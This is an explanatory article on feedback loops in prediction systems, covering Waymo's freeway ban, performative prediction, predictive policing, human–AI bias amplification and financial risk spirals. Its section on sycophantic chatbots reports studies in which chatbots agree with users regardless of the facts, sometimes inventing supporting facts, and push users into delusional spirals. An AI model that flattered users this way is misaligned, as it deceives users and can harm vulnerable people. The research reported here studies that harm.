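Waymo's human benchmarks also exclude freeways. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and another seemed to try to get past a police traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back vehicles. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective action, but these evidently did not solve the problem.

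Waymo says the Route 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). But three cars made the same mistake at the same closure, which suggests that their errors are not independent, as we would expect if they run the same software. Waymo also paused its freeway rides outside California, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

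Freeways also make stopping more dangerous, because traffic approaches a stationary car at high speed. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained helper prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour. When Waymo described the tool to Markey in February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

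## Predictions that change the people and data they describe

Most statistical guarantees, including the bound on a driverless car's crash rate, assume that future data will resemble past data. An outside event such as a blackout can break that assumption, but so can the model itself. If a bank's model predicts that a customer is likely to default, the bank may charge that customer a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

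Researchers call it performative prediction when deploying a model changes the data it is meant to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where it describes statements that perform an act, as saying "I apologize" does. The effect can be welcome. Some American school districts predict which pupils may fail to graduate and then help them, so the predictions turn out wrong when the help works.

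### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's prediction into a range that contains the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Suppose a lender's model predicts how much each borrower will repay. The lender takes 99 past borrowers whose data it did not use for training and records the size of the model's error for each. It picks the 90th smallest error, say €400. For each new borrower, it reports the model's prediction plus or minus €400.

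Suppose the new borrower is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that every order in which the 100 could have arrived is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, which gives the guarantee. This argument works for any model, even a neural network that nobody understands. It requires only exchangeability, but *Performative Risk Control* (2025) notes that this condition often fails in practice.

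Statisticians can repair some of these failures. If the new borrowers are younger than the old ones, the lender can give younger past borrowers more weight, a method that *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) covers models that choose their own test cases, such as a program that proposes new molecules and predicts how well they will work. Both methods assume that the prediction doesn't change a given case's outcome, which is true for a molecule but not for a borrower whose interest rate depends on the prediction.

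Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, took real credit data and simulated applicants who changed their details in response to a lender's model. As the simulated response grew stronger, ranges based on the old data stayed about as wide as before, but they contained the truth far less often than the promised 90%. The lender could not have foreseen this from the old data, which predated the applicants' response.

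### When retraining settles

Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining the model, but the new model changes the data again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, proved that repeated retraining settles on one model if

ε < γ/β.

The three symbols describe the data and the loss, which is the measure of error that training minimises:

- ε is how strongly the data respond to the model. If the model's parameters change by one unit, the data shift by at most ε units on average.
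- β is how strongly the data affect training. It limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit.
- γ is how sharply the loss rises on either side of the best model. If γ is small, many models fit almost equally well, so a small change in the data can move the best one a long way.

A shift in the data moves the retrained model by at most β/γ times as much. One round of deployment and retraining therefore multiplies the difference between two models by at most εβ/γ. This factor is the loop's error gain, and the condition requires it to be below 1. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) showed that the bound cannot be improved in general, because in some problems the difference shrinks no faster.

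Estimating an average is the simplest example. Suppose a shop forecasts how many bottles of a drink it will sell per day. It would sell 10 if it forecast none, and each bottle in the forecast adds half a bottle of sales because staff give the drink more shelf space when the forecast is higher. The shop trains its model, a single number, by minimising half the squared error, for which β and γ are both 1. Retraining therefore settles if the response, here 0.5, is below 1. The table starts from a forecast of 10 and also shows a stronger response and a negative one. A negative response could occur if the shop raised the drink's price whenever it expected high demand.

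| Extra sales per bottle forecast | First forecast | After 1 retraining | After 2 | After 3 | After 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 20.0 | Settles at 20 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 21 | 33.1 | 46.4 | 185 | Grows without limit |
| −0.5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 6.7 | Settles at 6.7 |

With a response of 1.1, each new forecast exactly matches the sales figures it was trained on but misses the next day's sales by more than the last forecast did. In a real shop, the growth would eventually stop because of a limit the model leaves out, such as the number of customers or the amount of shelf space.

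Even a loop that settles can enlarge errors. If the shop would sell 11 bottles instead of 10 without a forecast, the model settles at 22 instead of 20, so a difference of 1 becomes 2. With a response of 0.9, the same difference becomes 10.

Some feedback loops reduce errors because people's reactions counteract the prediction. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) describes a travel-time app where predicting a slow trip makes the trip faster, because fewer people take the route. Suppose the trip usually takes 30 minutes, and a forecast above or below 30 moves the actual time half as far in the opposite direction. A forecast of 40 minutes then produces a trip of 25. Using 25 as the next forecast produces a trip of 32.5, and repeating this soon brings the forecasts to 30. In this example, the app could not do better with any other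 forecast.

### Smaller steps and outside data

Many developers adjust a deployed model a little at a time by gradient descent, moving its parameters in the direction that reduces the loss, instead of refitting it from scratch. Perdomo and colleagues could prove that this process settles only by assuming a stricter condition. For the shop, the response must be below a limit that depends on the step size and is at most 0.5. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that the threshold is again γ/β. Below it, gradient descent settles with a suitable step size, but at or above it, no step size works for some problems.

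The shop with a response of 1.1 is one of these problems, since smaller steps only slow the growth. But the threshold doesn't depend on the direction of the response, so it can be too strict. If drivers overreact by a factor of 1.5, full retraining turns a forecast of 32 minutes into 27, then 34.5, then about 23. With the same drivers, an app that moves its forecast only a fifth of the way towards the latest travel time halves its error each round.

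Training on older data can also help. In a related setting with a different measure of the data's response, Khorsandi and colleagues proved that training on an average of the last two datasets raises the permitted gain from 1 to about 1.15. In the shop example, the forecast still grows by nearly 7% each round with the same averaging.

A larger improvement is possible if some of the data come from people the model does not influence. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) proves that if a share α of the data comes from such people, the condition becomes ε < γ/((1 − α)β). Suppose a fifth of the shop's records come from a second branch that ignores the forecast and always sells 10 bottles a day. The gain then falls from 1.1 to 0.88, and the forecast settles at 83 bottles. If half the records come from that branch, the forecast settles at 22.

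These forecasts are stable but inaccurate for both branches. At a forecast of 83, the first branch sells 102 bottles and the second still sells 10.

The outside data also have to stay reasonably constant, or the point at which the model would settle keeps moving. Lee and Zrnic tested this with credit records and simulated responses. A larger outside share brought the retrained models closer to the stable models' performance when the outside group stayed the same, but widened the gap when that group changed at random in each round.

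### Stable models can still be bad

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining on the data collected after its deployment would return the same model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because those data never give the developer a reason to doubt it. A different model might still do much better once people had responded to it.

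In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) proved that a stable model can even be the worst one available. In a version of their example, a company chooses how many units x of a product to promote, and its profit is x × demand − x²/2. Demand is 0.75x, but the company treats last year's demand as fixed. If it starts at 10 units, demand is 7.5 and the profit is 25. Given a demand of 7.5, the best choice appears to be 7.5 units, but demand then falls to 5.6 and the profit to 14. The company keeps retraining until it promotes nothing and earns nothing. Retraining settles there, as the theorem guarantees, because the error gain is 0.75.

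In this example, retraining leads to the worst outcome whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Miller and colleagues show that if ε is below γ/(2β) and the way the data respond meets a further condition, the loss after people have responded has a single lowest point, which a developer can find by experimenting with different models. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a developer can confirm that a model is stable using only the data it produces, but confirming that it is the best requires knowing how people would respond to every alternative.

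The best model by the developer's own measure may also be bad for the people it describes. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a yes-or-no outcome depends partly on the score. Suppose 70% of one group and 30% of another would repay a loan if both received a neutral score, and each 10-point increase in the score raises repayment by 2.5 points. The stable model gives the first group a score of 77%, and 77% then repay. The model with the lowest squared error gives them 90%, but only 80% repay. The exaggerated scores push the two groups' repayment rates further apart, which makes each person's outcome easier to predict.

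### Conformal prediction after retraining

A lender can restore the conformal guarantee by waiting until retraining has settled and then measuring the model's errors on fresh data. Mahrous and Di Pietro studied when this works. In their notation, L is the most the probability of any event can change when the model changes by one unit. If the final model is a distance δ from the stable one, a 90% guarantee falls to 90% minus Lδ at the stable point. For example, if L is 0.5 and δ is 0.04, the guarantee falls to 88%.

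In the lending example, a bank lends to everyone above a cutoff score between 0 and 1. L is the effect of a loan on the chance of default, multiplied by the density of applicants near the cutoff. If a loan changes that chance by 10 percentage points and the density is at most 3, L is 0.3. The loop is stronger when a loan changes the chance of default more, or when a small change in the cutoff affects more applicants.

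If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both coverage and useful ranges in every such environment, however much data it collects. The proof compares two worlds in which people respond almost identically. The share who repay is always slightly above the prediction in one world and slightly below it in the other. If the difference is one in 10,000 each way, 1,000 observations would differ by only about 0.2 repayments on average, so the lender cannot tell which world it is in. But after repeated retraining, nearly everyone repays in the first world and almost nobody does in the second. The only prediction that is safe in both worlds is "repay or default", which is useless.

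When L is below 1, the guarantee is possible but needs more data. As in the shop, the loop enlarges a small error by a factor of 1/(1 − L), so the lender has to shrink the original error by the same factor. Because statistical errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, this takes about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data, which is 4 times as much for L = 0.5 and 100 times for L = 0.9. In a simulation with a simple population, the fitted requirement rose from about 200 observations at L = 0 to about 1,300 at L = 0.7. This was less than the predicted elevenfold increase because part of the requirement did not depend on L.

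In the credit simulation, calibrating on fresh data after retraining kept coverage close to 90%, though the ranges became much wider when applicants responded strongly. The guarantee holds on average over all applicants, so it could fail for a particular group. The lender also has to know L. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest estimating it from pilot deployments, but a pilot may understate the response if people learn to adapt only once the model is widely used.

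### Predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to decide where to send patrols. Police record some crimes because residents report them and others because officers find them on patrol. Where the software sends patrols affects which crimes officers find, so sending more patrols to an area can produce more records there, which can lead the software to send even more patrols.

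*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop as an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball represents a recorded crime in area A, and each black ball represents one in area B. Every day the software draws a ball at random, sends an officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds another ball of that colour.

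Suppose both areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The long-run share of patrols sent to area A is then equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100%. The software never detects that the crime rates are equal, because when an area has few patrols, there are also few chances to correct its record.

If the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B, the model eventually sends every patrol to B, though this can take a very long time. If each area starts with 100 records and nobody deletes any, B's typical share of patrols reaches 60% after about 14,000 records and 90% after more than three trillion. The loop is much faster when the difference in crime is larger or old records are deleted sooner.

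Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day. Each crime record had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to mimic real software, which gives less weight to old crimes. If patrols were proportional to crime, the first area would get 56.7% of them, but within 1,000 simulated days it got almost all of them.

Residents' reports weaken the feedback loop because they don't depend on where officers go. If reports follow the true crime rates and count as much as police discoveries, the urn formula gives the first area about 60% of patrols, which is far closer to the correct 56.7% than to 100%. The assumption that reports follow true crime rates is optimistic, since people are much less likely to call the police about some crimes and in some areas.

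As a correction, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a larger share of the crimes discovered in heavily patrolled areas. If 90% of patrols go to area A and 10% to area B, the software ignores 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. A gets nine times as many patrols, but the software keeps a ninth as large a share of its discoveries, so patrols no longer affect the balance of the records. In the urn simulations, this brought patrols to the right proportions. It also worked with PredPol, a commercial program, in simulations of one year on the Oakland data, though the results remained noisy. The correction assumes that officers are equally good at finding crime everywhere, so it can't remove a bias in whom they stop or what they choose to record.

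A later simulation suggests that "hot-spot" policing, which sends officers to places with many recent crimes, can have the same problem as predictive software. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used crime records from Baltimore to compare it with PredPol. Both produced feedback loops over 300 simulated days. Bias grew faster under PredPol, but PredPol was fairer and more accurate on average. When the simulation used all crime records, patrols became concentrated mostly in White neighbourhoods, contrary to what many people expect of such software.

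All these results come from simulated patrols, though the simulations start from real records. The urn model also leaves out the possibility that patrols deter crime. Deterrence would weaken the feedback loop, because an area with more officers would then have fewer crimes to record. Only data from real patrols could show which effect is larger.

### People who learn from a biased AI

Laboratory experiments provide more direct evidence about loops between people and AI systems. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first, people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces in each set were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad.

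The researchers trained an image classifier on the answers of 50 people. A new group then did the task with the classifier's help. Each person gave an answer, saw the classifier's answer, and decided whether to change their own. The table shows how often each group chose "more sad" before seeing anyone else's answer to the same set.

| Who judged the faces | Share of sets judged more sad |
|---|---|
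| First group of 50 people | 53.1% |
| Classifier trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| New group, before working with the classifier | 49.9% |
| New group, average while working with it | 56.3% |
| New group, last block of trials | 61.4% |

A bias of 3 percentage points in the first group became 15 in the classifier and 11 in the second group by the end. The classifier enlarged the bias because people's answers were noisy. When training labels contain little reliable information about the faces, guessing the more common answer improves the score. The researchers confirmed this by training classifiers on artificial labels, 53% of which were "more sad". The classifier's bias stayed at 3 points when the labels were otherwise accurate, but it called every set of faces "more sad" when the labels were random.

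People did not enlarge the bias in the same way. Participants who learned from the first group's answers judged 54.8% of new sets as more sad, which is not clearly different from 53.1%. Others who worked with these participants' answers did not become more biased over time. When the researchers told participants that the classifier's answers came from another person, the participants' bias still grew, but by less.

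The researchers ran the loop only once and did not train a new classifier on the second group's answers. The experiment therefore shows that one pass can enlarge a bias about fourfold, but not whether another pass would do the same. The bias can't exceed 50 points, so it can't keep growing at that rate. The task was also hard and unfamiliar, which may have made participants more willing to trust a machine.

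The same process can reduce errors. A classifier trained on the correct answers was right 96% of the time and had almost no bias. Glickman and Sharot found that working with an accurate AI system improved people's judgement. People also corrected themselves with practice, without any help. The first group's share of "more sad" answers fell from 56.7% in the first block to 51.9% in the later blocks.

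### Sycophantic chatbots

A chatbot is sycophantic if it tends to agree with its user regardless of the facts. Sycophancy can create a loop within a single conversation, in which the user expresses a suspicion, the chatbot supports it, and the user returns with a stronger one. Some users have become convinced that they had made a great mathematical discovery or were living in a false universe. Researchers call this delusional spiraling.

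In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether a perfectly logical person could fall into a delusional spiral. Their simulated user starts out undecided between a true and a false claim. In each round, the user states an opinion, choosing each claim with the probability they currently give it. The chatbot then looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks a fact at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the user's opinion, inventing a fact if necessary.

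The user knows how reliable the facts are but believes the chatbot is impartial, so each reported fact multiplies the user's odds for the claim it supports by 1.5. The user becomes 99% sure of the false claim after hearing 12 more facts for it than against it.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, the user almost never became 99% sure of the false claim. With an always sycophantic chatbot, this happened in half the conversations, because the chatbot reinforced whichever opinion the user expressed early on. Even 10% sycophantic answers raised the rate measurably. A chatbot that invented facts at random, without trying to agree, also misled some users, but fewer.

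Making the chatbot truthful reduced spirals but did not eliminate them. A truthful chatbot can still choose which fact to report. If it has two facts to choose from, and each independently has a 40% chance of supporting the false claim, the chance that at least one supports it is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. Warning the user about sycophancy also helped, but only partly. Chandra and colleagues point to the transcripts of two real users who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral.

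The simulated user hears only from the chatbot, which makes the loop stronger than it would be for most people. A friend or a newspaper would provide information that doesn't depend on the user's opinion, like the second branch in the shop example. The people most at risk may therefore be those who talk to a chatbot for long periods and to few other people, though the simulation doesn't test this.

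*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested a similar theory in an online experiment with human participants, who tried to discover a hidden rule while talking to an AI agent. It found that such conversations can lead people to beliefs far from reality. A wrong belief about a puzzle is much less serious than a delusion, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the mechanism than for any estimate of the danger.

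Evidence from ordinary use consists mainly of individual cases. Chandra and colleagues note that a support group, the Human Line Project, had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiraling. They also cite reports that link serious cases to at least 14 deaths. These cases show that the problem is real for some users, but not how common it is or how many of those users would have developed delusions without a chatbot.

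Training on human feedback may also create a slower loop, because people tend to give agreeable answers better ratings. The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science*, which found that sycophantic answers made people less willing to repair conflicts with others, but more trusting of the AI system and more dependent on it. This harm will look like an improvement to developers who judge a chatbot by how much its users like and trust it.

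## Financial risk models that ignore their own effect on the market

Banks and investment funds have the same problem as the shop that retrains its forecast on its own sales, but their feedback loop can run in minutes. A bank's risk model uses past prices to estimate how much the bank could lose. If the estimate is above the bank's limit, the bank sells assets, which changes the prices the model will use next. Most risk models leave out this effect of the bank's sales on prices.

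### Value-at-risk

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed over a set period. If a bank has a one-day VaR of $2.33 million at the 99% level, it should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred.

Suppose the bank holds $100 million of shares whose daily price changes have had a standard deviation of 1%. On a bell curve, a fall of more than 2.33 standard deviations has a 1% chance, so the figure is $2.33 million. The bank can check it by counting the days with larger losses, which should number two or three in 250 trading days.

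Treated as a certificate, value at risk (VaR) guarantees that losses will stay below a limit on 99% of days (G) if future prices behave like past ones (A). Condition A also includes the less obvious assumption that the bank's own trading does not affect the prices that determine its losses. This is nearly true for one small investor, but it can be false for a large bank or for many small investors who follow the same rule.

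VaR does not measure how large the rare losses are. Expected shortfall does, by averaging the losses beyond the VaR threshold. But banks usually estimate it from the same price history, so it relies on the same assumption.

The assumption matters most when banks use VaR as a limit. If the standard deviation doubles to 2%, the portfolio's VaR doubles too, and a bank already at its limit has to sell half its shares. Other banks with similar limits sell at the same time. Their sales lower prices and make them more volatile, which raises every bank's VaR again. In calm markets the loop reverses. If the standard deviation falls to 0.5%, the same limit allows the bank to hold $200 million of shares, so banks can take their largest positions when measured risk is lowest.

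### Endogenous risk and the Millennium Bridge

In 2002 the economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin called this problem endogenous risk, meaning risk from shocks that the financial system itself creates and amplifies. Exogenous risk comes from outside the system. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson, 2025) compares endogenous risk to poker, where a player's bets change what the other players do, and exogenous risk to roulette, where bets do not affect the ball.

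The same lecture uses London's Millennium Bridge as an example. The footbridge opened on 10 June 2000 after extensive tests, began to wobble violently within moments, and then closed for 18 months. People take about two steps per second, so each person pushes the bridge left and then right about once per second. The bridge tended to sway at the same rate.

If a thousand people step at random, their pushes mostly cancel, and the typical combined force is that of about 32 people (the square root of 1,000) instead of the full 1,000 if they all stepped together. The chance of them all falling into step is close to zero if they walk independently. But when the bridge moved slightly, people adjusted their stance to keep their balance, which pushed the bridge further and made them adjust again. Danielsson argues that this feedback made an outcome that had seemed almost impossible nearly certain.

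Later research suggests that the sway can grow even when walkers are out of step, because each person's effort to stay upright can add energy to it. Either way, a test without a crowd reacting to the sway would not reveal the problem.

### The leverage spiral

Borrowing creates a loop that is easy to calculate. A fund's leverage is its assets divided by its equity, which is its assets minus its debts. Suppose a fund has assets of 100, debts of 90 and equity of 10, and has to keep its leverage at 10. If prices fall by 1%, its assets are worth 99 and its equity 9, so its leverage rises to 11. To get back to 10, the fund has to sell 9 of assets and use the money to repay debt, leaving it with assets of 90.

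If these sales do not affect prices, nothing more happens. But if each unit sold lowers the price by 0.05%, selling 9 units lowers it by another 0.45%, and the fund has to sell again. Each fall causes another one 0.45 times as large, so the error gain is 0.45. As in the error recurrence, the falls add up to 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8% instead of 1%. If each unit sold lowers the price by 0.12%, the gain is 1.08, and each fall causes a larger one.

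A single fund cannot sustain this, because it has less to sell after each round and the gain drops. At an impact of 0.12%, prices fall by about 6% in total, and the fund ends with assets of 53 and equity of 5.3.

The loop gets stronger when other funds follow the same rule. With a second fund of the same size, the two sell a total of 18 after a 1% fall, and the gain at the lower price impact doubles to 0.9. A third fund raises it to 1.35. A fund that measured only the effect of its own sales would still calculate a gain of 0.45. Lower leverage weakens the loop. A fund with assets of 100 and leverage of 5 sells only 4 after a 1% fall, so its gain is 0.2.

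In Danielsson's example of a larger shock, a bank has $1,000 of assets, $200 of equity and a leverage limit of 5. A 10% fall in prices halves its equity and forces it to sell $400 of assets, which would leave it with $500. But if the bank starts with 100 units and each one it sells lowers the price by 0.1%, prices fall by 15% in total, and the bank ends with about $365 of assets.

### Portfolio insurance and the crash of 1987

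On 19 October 1987, stock markets fell by around 23%. Danielsson considers an automatic trading strategy called portfolio insurance a key reason for the fall. The example shows that a spiral can happen without borrowed money.

An investor can insure a share by buying a put option, which gives the right to sell the share at a fixed price. In the 1980s, funds tried to get the same protection without options by using a formula to decide how much of their holding to sell as the price fell and how much to buy back if it rose. The formula assumed they could trade at the market price without changing it.

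Danielsson simulates an investor who wants to be able to sell a $100 share for at least $90 nine weeks later. The table compares the share price with and without the effect of the investor's sales.

| Weeks left | Price without the effect of sales | Price with the effect of sales | Share of holding sold when sales affect the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | $100.00 | $100.00 | 14% |
| 6 | $101.00 | $99.30 | 12% |
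| 4 | $91.00 | $96.80 | 14% |
| 3 | $89.70 | $90.20 | 47% |
| 2 | $82.10 | $52.60 | 100% |
| 1 | $80.60 | $23.80 | 100% |
| 0 | $84.20 | $24.80 | 100% |

For the first six weeks, the two prices stay within $6 of each other. Then the price approaches $90, the formula requires large sales, and the sales cause a crash. The investor sells more than half the holding at $52.60 and ends with $71.50 in cash instead of the promised $90. If sales had no effect on the price, the investor would have ended with $87.60, slightly below $90 because the strategy trades only once a week.

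In the real crash, formal portfolio insurance covered $60–90 billion of shares, only about 3% of the market. Between Wednesday 14 October and Friday 16 October, prices fell by 10%. Under their formulas, funds should have sold $12 billion, but they managed to sell only $4 billion, leaving about $8 billion to sell when trading resumed on Monday.

Portfolio insurance was probably not the only cause, since markets also fell in countries where few investors used it. But the episode shows why a record of success can mislead. Danielsson points out that such selling stays invisible while trading is below some critical level, which nobody knows in advance. Each fund could have tested its formula for years while few others used it. As more funds adopted it, the formula's assumption became false, even though the funds already using it had changed nothing.

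### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund founded by the bond trader John Meriwether, whose experts included the economists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes. It looked for small differences in price between similar assets, such as government bonds, and bet that the differences would shrink. Each bet earned little, so the fund borrowed heavily to increase its returns. It returned 43% and 41% after fees in its first two years. By September 1997 it had $6.7 billion of its own capital and $126.4 billion of assets, a leverage ratio of 19.

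The fund's VaR model in 1998 implied that losing all its capital in one year would take an event ten standard deviations from the average, which has a probability of less than 1 in 10²³ on a bell curve. The fund lost almost all its capital that year.

Danielsson describes how the conditions built up:

1. Other funds and the trading desks of LTCM's own lenders copied its bets. This reduced the profits, so LTCM moved into less familiar trades, including large sales of long-dated options that would pay off if markets stayed calm.
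2. LTCM lost 6.7% in May 1998 and 10.1% in June. Its capital shrank faster than its assets, so its leverage rose to 31. At that level, a fall of 3.2% in the value of its assets would wipe it out.
3. Russia defaulted on its debt on 17 August. Investors panicked, and a standard measure of expected stock-market volatility, whose long-run average was 17%, rose to 45%. Bets that had seemed unrelated began to lose money together.
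4. Lenders demanded more collateral. LTCM had to sell, the sales moved prices further against it, and the new losses led to more demands.

In the first three weeks of September, its equity fell from $2.3 billion to $600 million. The US central bank then organised a $3.625 billion rescue.

Danielsson considers LTCM's collapse nearly certain "given the right conditions", rather than just very bad luck. One collapse is not enough to establish how likely such a collapse was, and the Russian default was a real external shock. But the VaR figure was clearly wrong by an enormous factor, because it treated the fund's losses as independent when the same sellers were causing most of them during the crisis.

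LTCM's forecast that volatility would fall eventually came true, and its rescuers made a profit. Danielsson argues that volatility stayed high partly because other traders knew LTCM was in trouble, so it could return to normal only after the fund had failed. If that is right, the fund's size prevented its forecast from coming true in time to save it.

### Circuit breakers

After the 1987 crash, American regulators introduced circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices fall too far. Under the current rules, for most of the trading day, trading across the US stock market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, trading ends for the day.

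A trading halt interrupts the spiral between rounds. During the halt, investors who are not forced to sell have time to notice that prices are low and bring in money. If enough of them do, the next sale lowers the price by less, and the gain drops below 1.

But a trading halt does not remove the reason for selling. The market was closed for more than two days over the weekend before 19 October 1987, and sellers still had unfinished sales to make on Monday. Traders who expect a halt may also rush to sell before it begins. China introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016 that closed the market on two of its first four trading days. Regulators suspended it that week because many believed it had made the panic worse. A circuit breaker therefore works best when selling comes from confusion or a faulty program, and less well when sellers have limits they must still meet after the market reopens.

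### A formula for amplification by AI

AI could strengthen these loops if many investors use systems that make the same mistakes. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, express the strength of the loop as

r = φρβ/λ′.

The symbols have these meanings:

- φ is the share of institutions that rely on AI.
- ρ is how similar the AI systems' signals are.
- β is how strongly a wrong price changes the real value of the asset, for example by making it harder for a company to borrow.
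- λ′ is how far trading moves the price.

As in performative prediction, AI systems retrain on prices that their own earlier predictions have influenced. This loop multiplies losses in extreme events by 1/(1 − r), where r is the error gain. Meng and Chen estimate φ at about 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28, and put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18–54% larger than without the loop.

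Their main data come from quarterly filings in which American investment managers list their holdings. The full set covers 99.5 million holdings by 10,957 managers from 2013 to 2024. They compared the portfolios of managers with at least $500 million before and after late 2016, when they say the industry's first wave of deep learning came. The average similarity between two portfolios, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.089 to 0.100. The overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%.

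The filings do not show which managers use AI to invest, so Meng and Chen infer it from the date, words in company filings, and the similarity of the portfolios. The number of filings that mention "artificial intelligence" rose from 196 in 2013 to at least 10,000 a year from 2021, but a company can mention AI without trading on its advice. Meng and Chen estimate φ from the trend towards similar portfolios, which index funds or the growth of a few giant technology companies could also cause. They try to rule out these explanations with several checks, and describe their causal evidence as suggestive.

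The feedback parameter β is even less certain. The paper estimates it from how slowly the gap closes between a share's price and the value implied by analysts' forecasts. The gap would also close slowly if investors took time to learn. The final range is sensitive to such errors. If φ were 0.35 instead of 0.70 and nothing else changed, the amplification would be only 8–21%. Quarterly filings also cannot show what happens in a crash that lasts hours, and the paper's figures for price movements within a day come from the model.

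The formula is puzzling because price impact is in the denominator, so the loop gets stronger when trading moves prices less. In the leverage spiral, a smaller impact makes the loop weaker. Meng and Chen describe a fall in λ′ as a loss of market depth (the market's ability to absorb trades), but they define λ in their table of symbols as the inverse of depth, so a lower value would normally mean a deeper market. Their model also produces no amplification if β is zero, although forced sales can amplify a price fall without changing what a company is worth. The 18–54% range is therefore better read as an illustration of such a loop than as a measurement.

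### A simulation of AI-managed savings

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a market in which AI agents manage many clients' savings. Each agent uses one of a few underlying AI models to form views on shares, checks its client's risk every day, and trades immediately. Half the agents cut their holdings when volatility rises, much as a bank with a VaR limit does. Three in ten halve their holdings after a 15% loss. The simulation starts from real returns on 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022, and the agents' trades then move the prices.

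Kohli found that in the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents caused a fall of at least 0.6% when they managed 1% of the market, 1.4% when they managed 5%, and 2.2% when they managed 15%. These falls were about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those under an older kind of automatic adviser, which used the same views but reviewed each client once a month, with different clients on different days. The exact ratio is uncertain because each comparison used only three simulated histories. At a 5% share, the ratio was 1.8, with a margin of error of 0.8.

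The agents hardly changed ordinary volatility, which was 19.5% a year without them and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market. A regulator who watched volatility would therefore miss the danger, as a bank might if it relied on VaR.

Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market.

| Crisis | Largest fall without agents | Change with agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1998, LTCM | 25.3% | 2.5 points deeper |
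| 2008, financial crisis | 67.8% | 1.5 points shallower |
| 2011, euro crisis | 18.8% | 1.8 points deeper |
| 2020, Covid | 39.7% | 8.6 points deeper |
| 2022, slow decline | 17.8% | No clear change |

The agents did the most damage in the fastest crash. In 2008 they sold early and bought again before prices reached their lowest point. This made the final fall slightly smaller, but they had already caused large falls along the way.

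The error gain in this simulation is surprisingly small. Kohli also ran a harsher version in which every agent had automatic selling rules and price impact did not level off as sales grew, but the estimated gain still reached only 0.06. Most of the damage came from many agents reacting to the same event at once, and little from repeated rounds of selling. However, the estimate averages over calm and stressed days, so the gain could be higher during a panic. Even with a gain well below 1, an environment can be dangerous if the first error is large.

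Kohli disagrees with Meng and Chen about whether using more varied AI models would help. In Meng and Chen's simulations, lowering the correlation between signals from 0.7 to 0.3, with a corresponding change in adoption, reduces the multiplier from 1.52 to 1.08. Kohli finds that splitting clients evenly among ten AI providers, instead of having one dominant provider, has no measurable effect on market-wide falls. Giving agents different settings for their selling rules reduces those falls by 52%, and spreading each trade over five days reduces them by 24%.

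Meng and Chen disagree with Kohli partly because they built their markets differently. Meng and Chen's market has a single asset, so a shared opinion moves the whole market. In Kohli's market, an agent that dislikes one share usually buys another, so shared opinions mostly move money between companies. Kohli's market seems closer to everyday investing, but a shared belief that all shares are about to fall would have an effect more like the one in Meng and Chen's market.

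Varied models do help in Kohli's simulation if one provider's model is wrong or someone has tampered with it. A false pessimistic signal lowered the market by up to 1.05% when the affected provider served about 80% of agents, but by only 0.19% when it served 10%.

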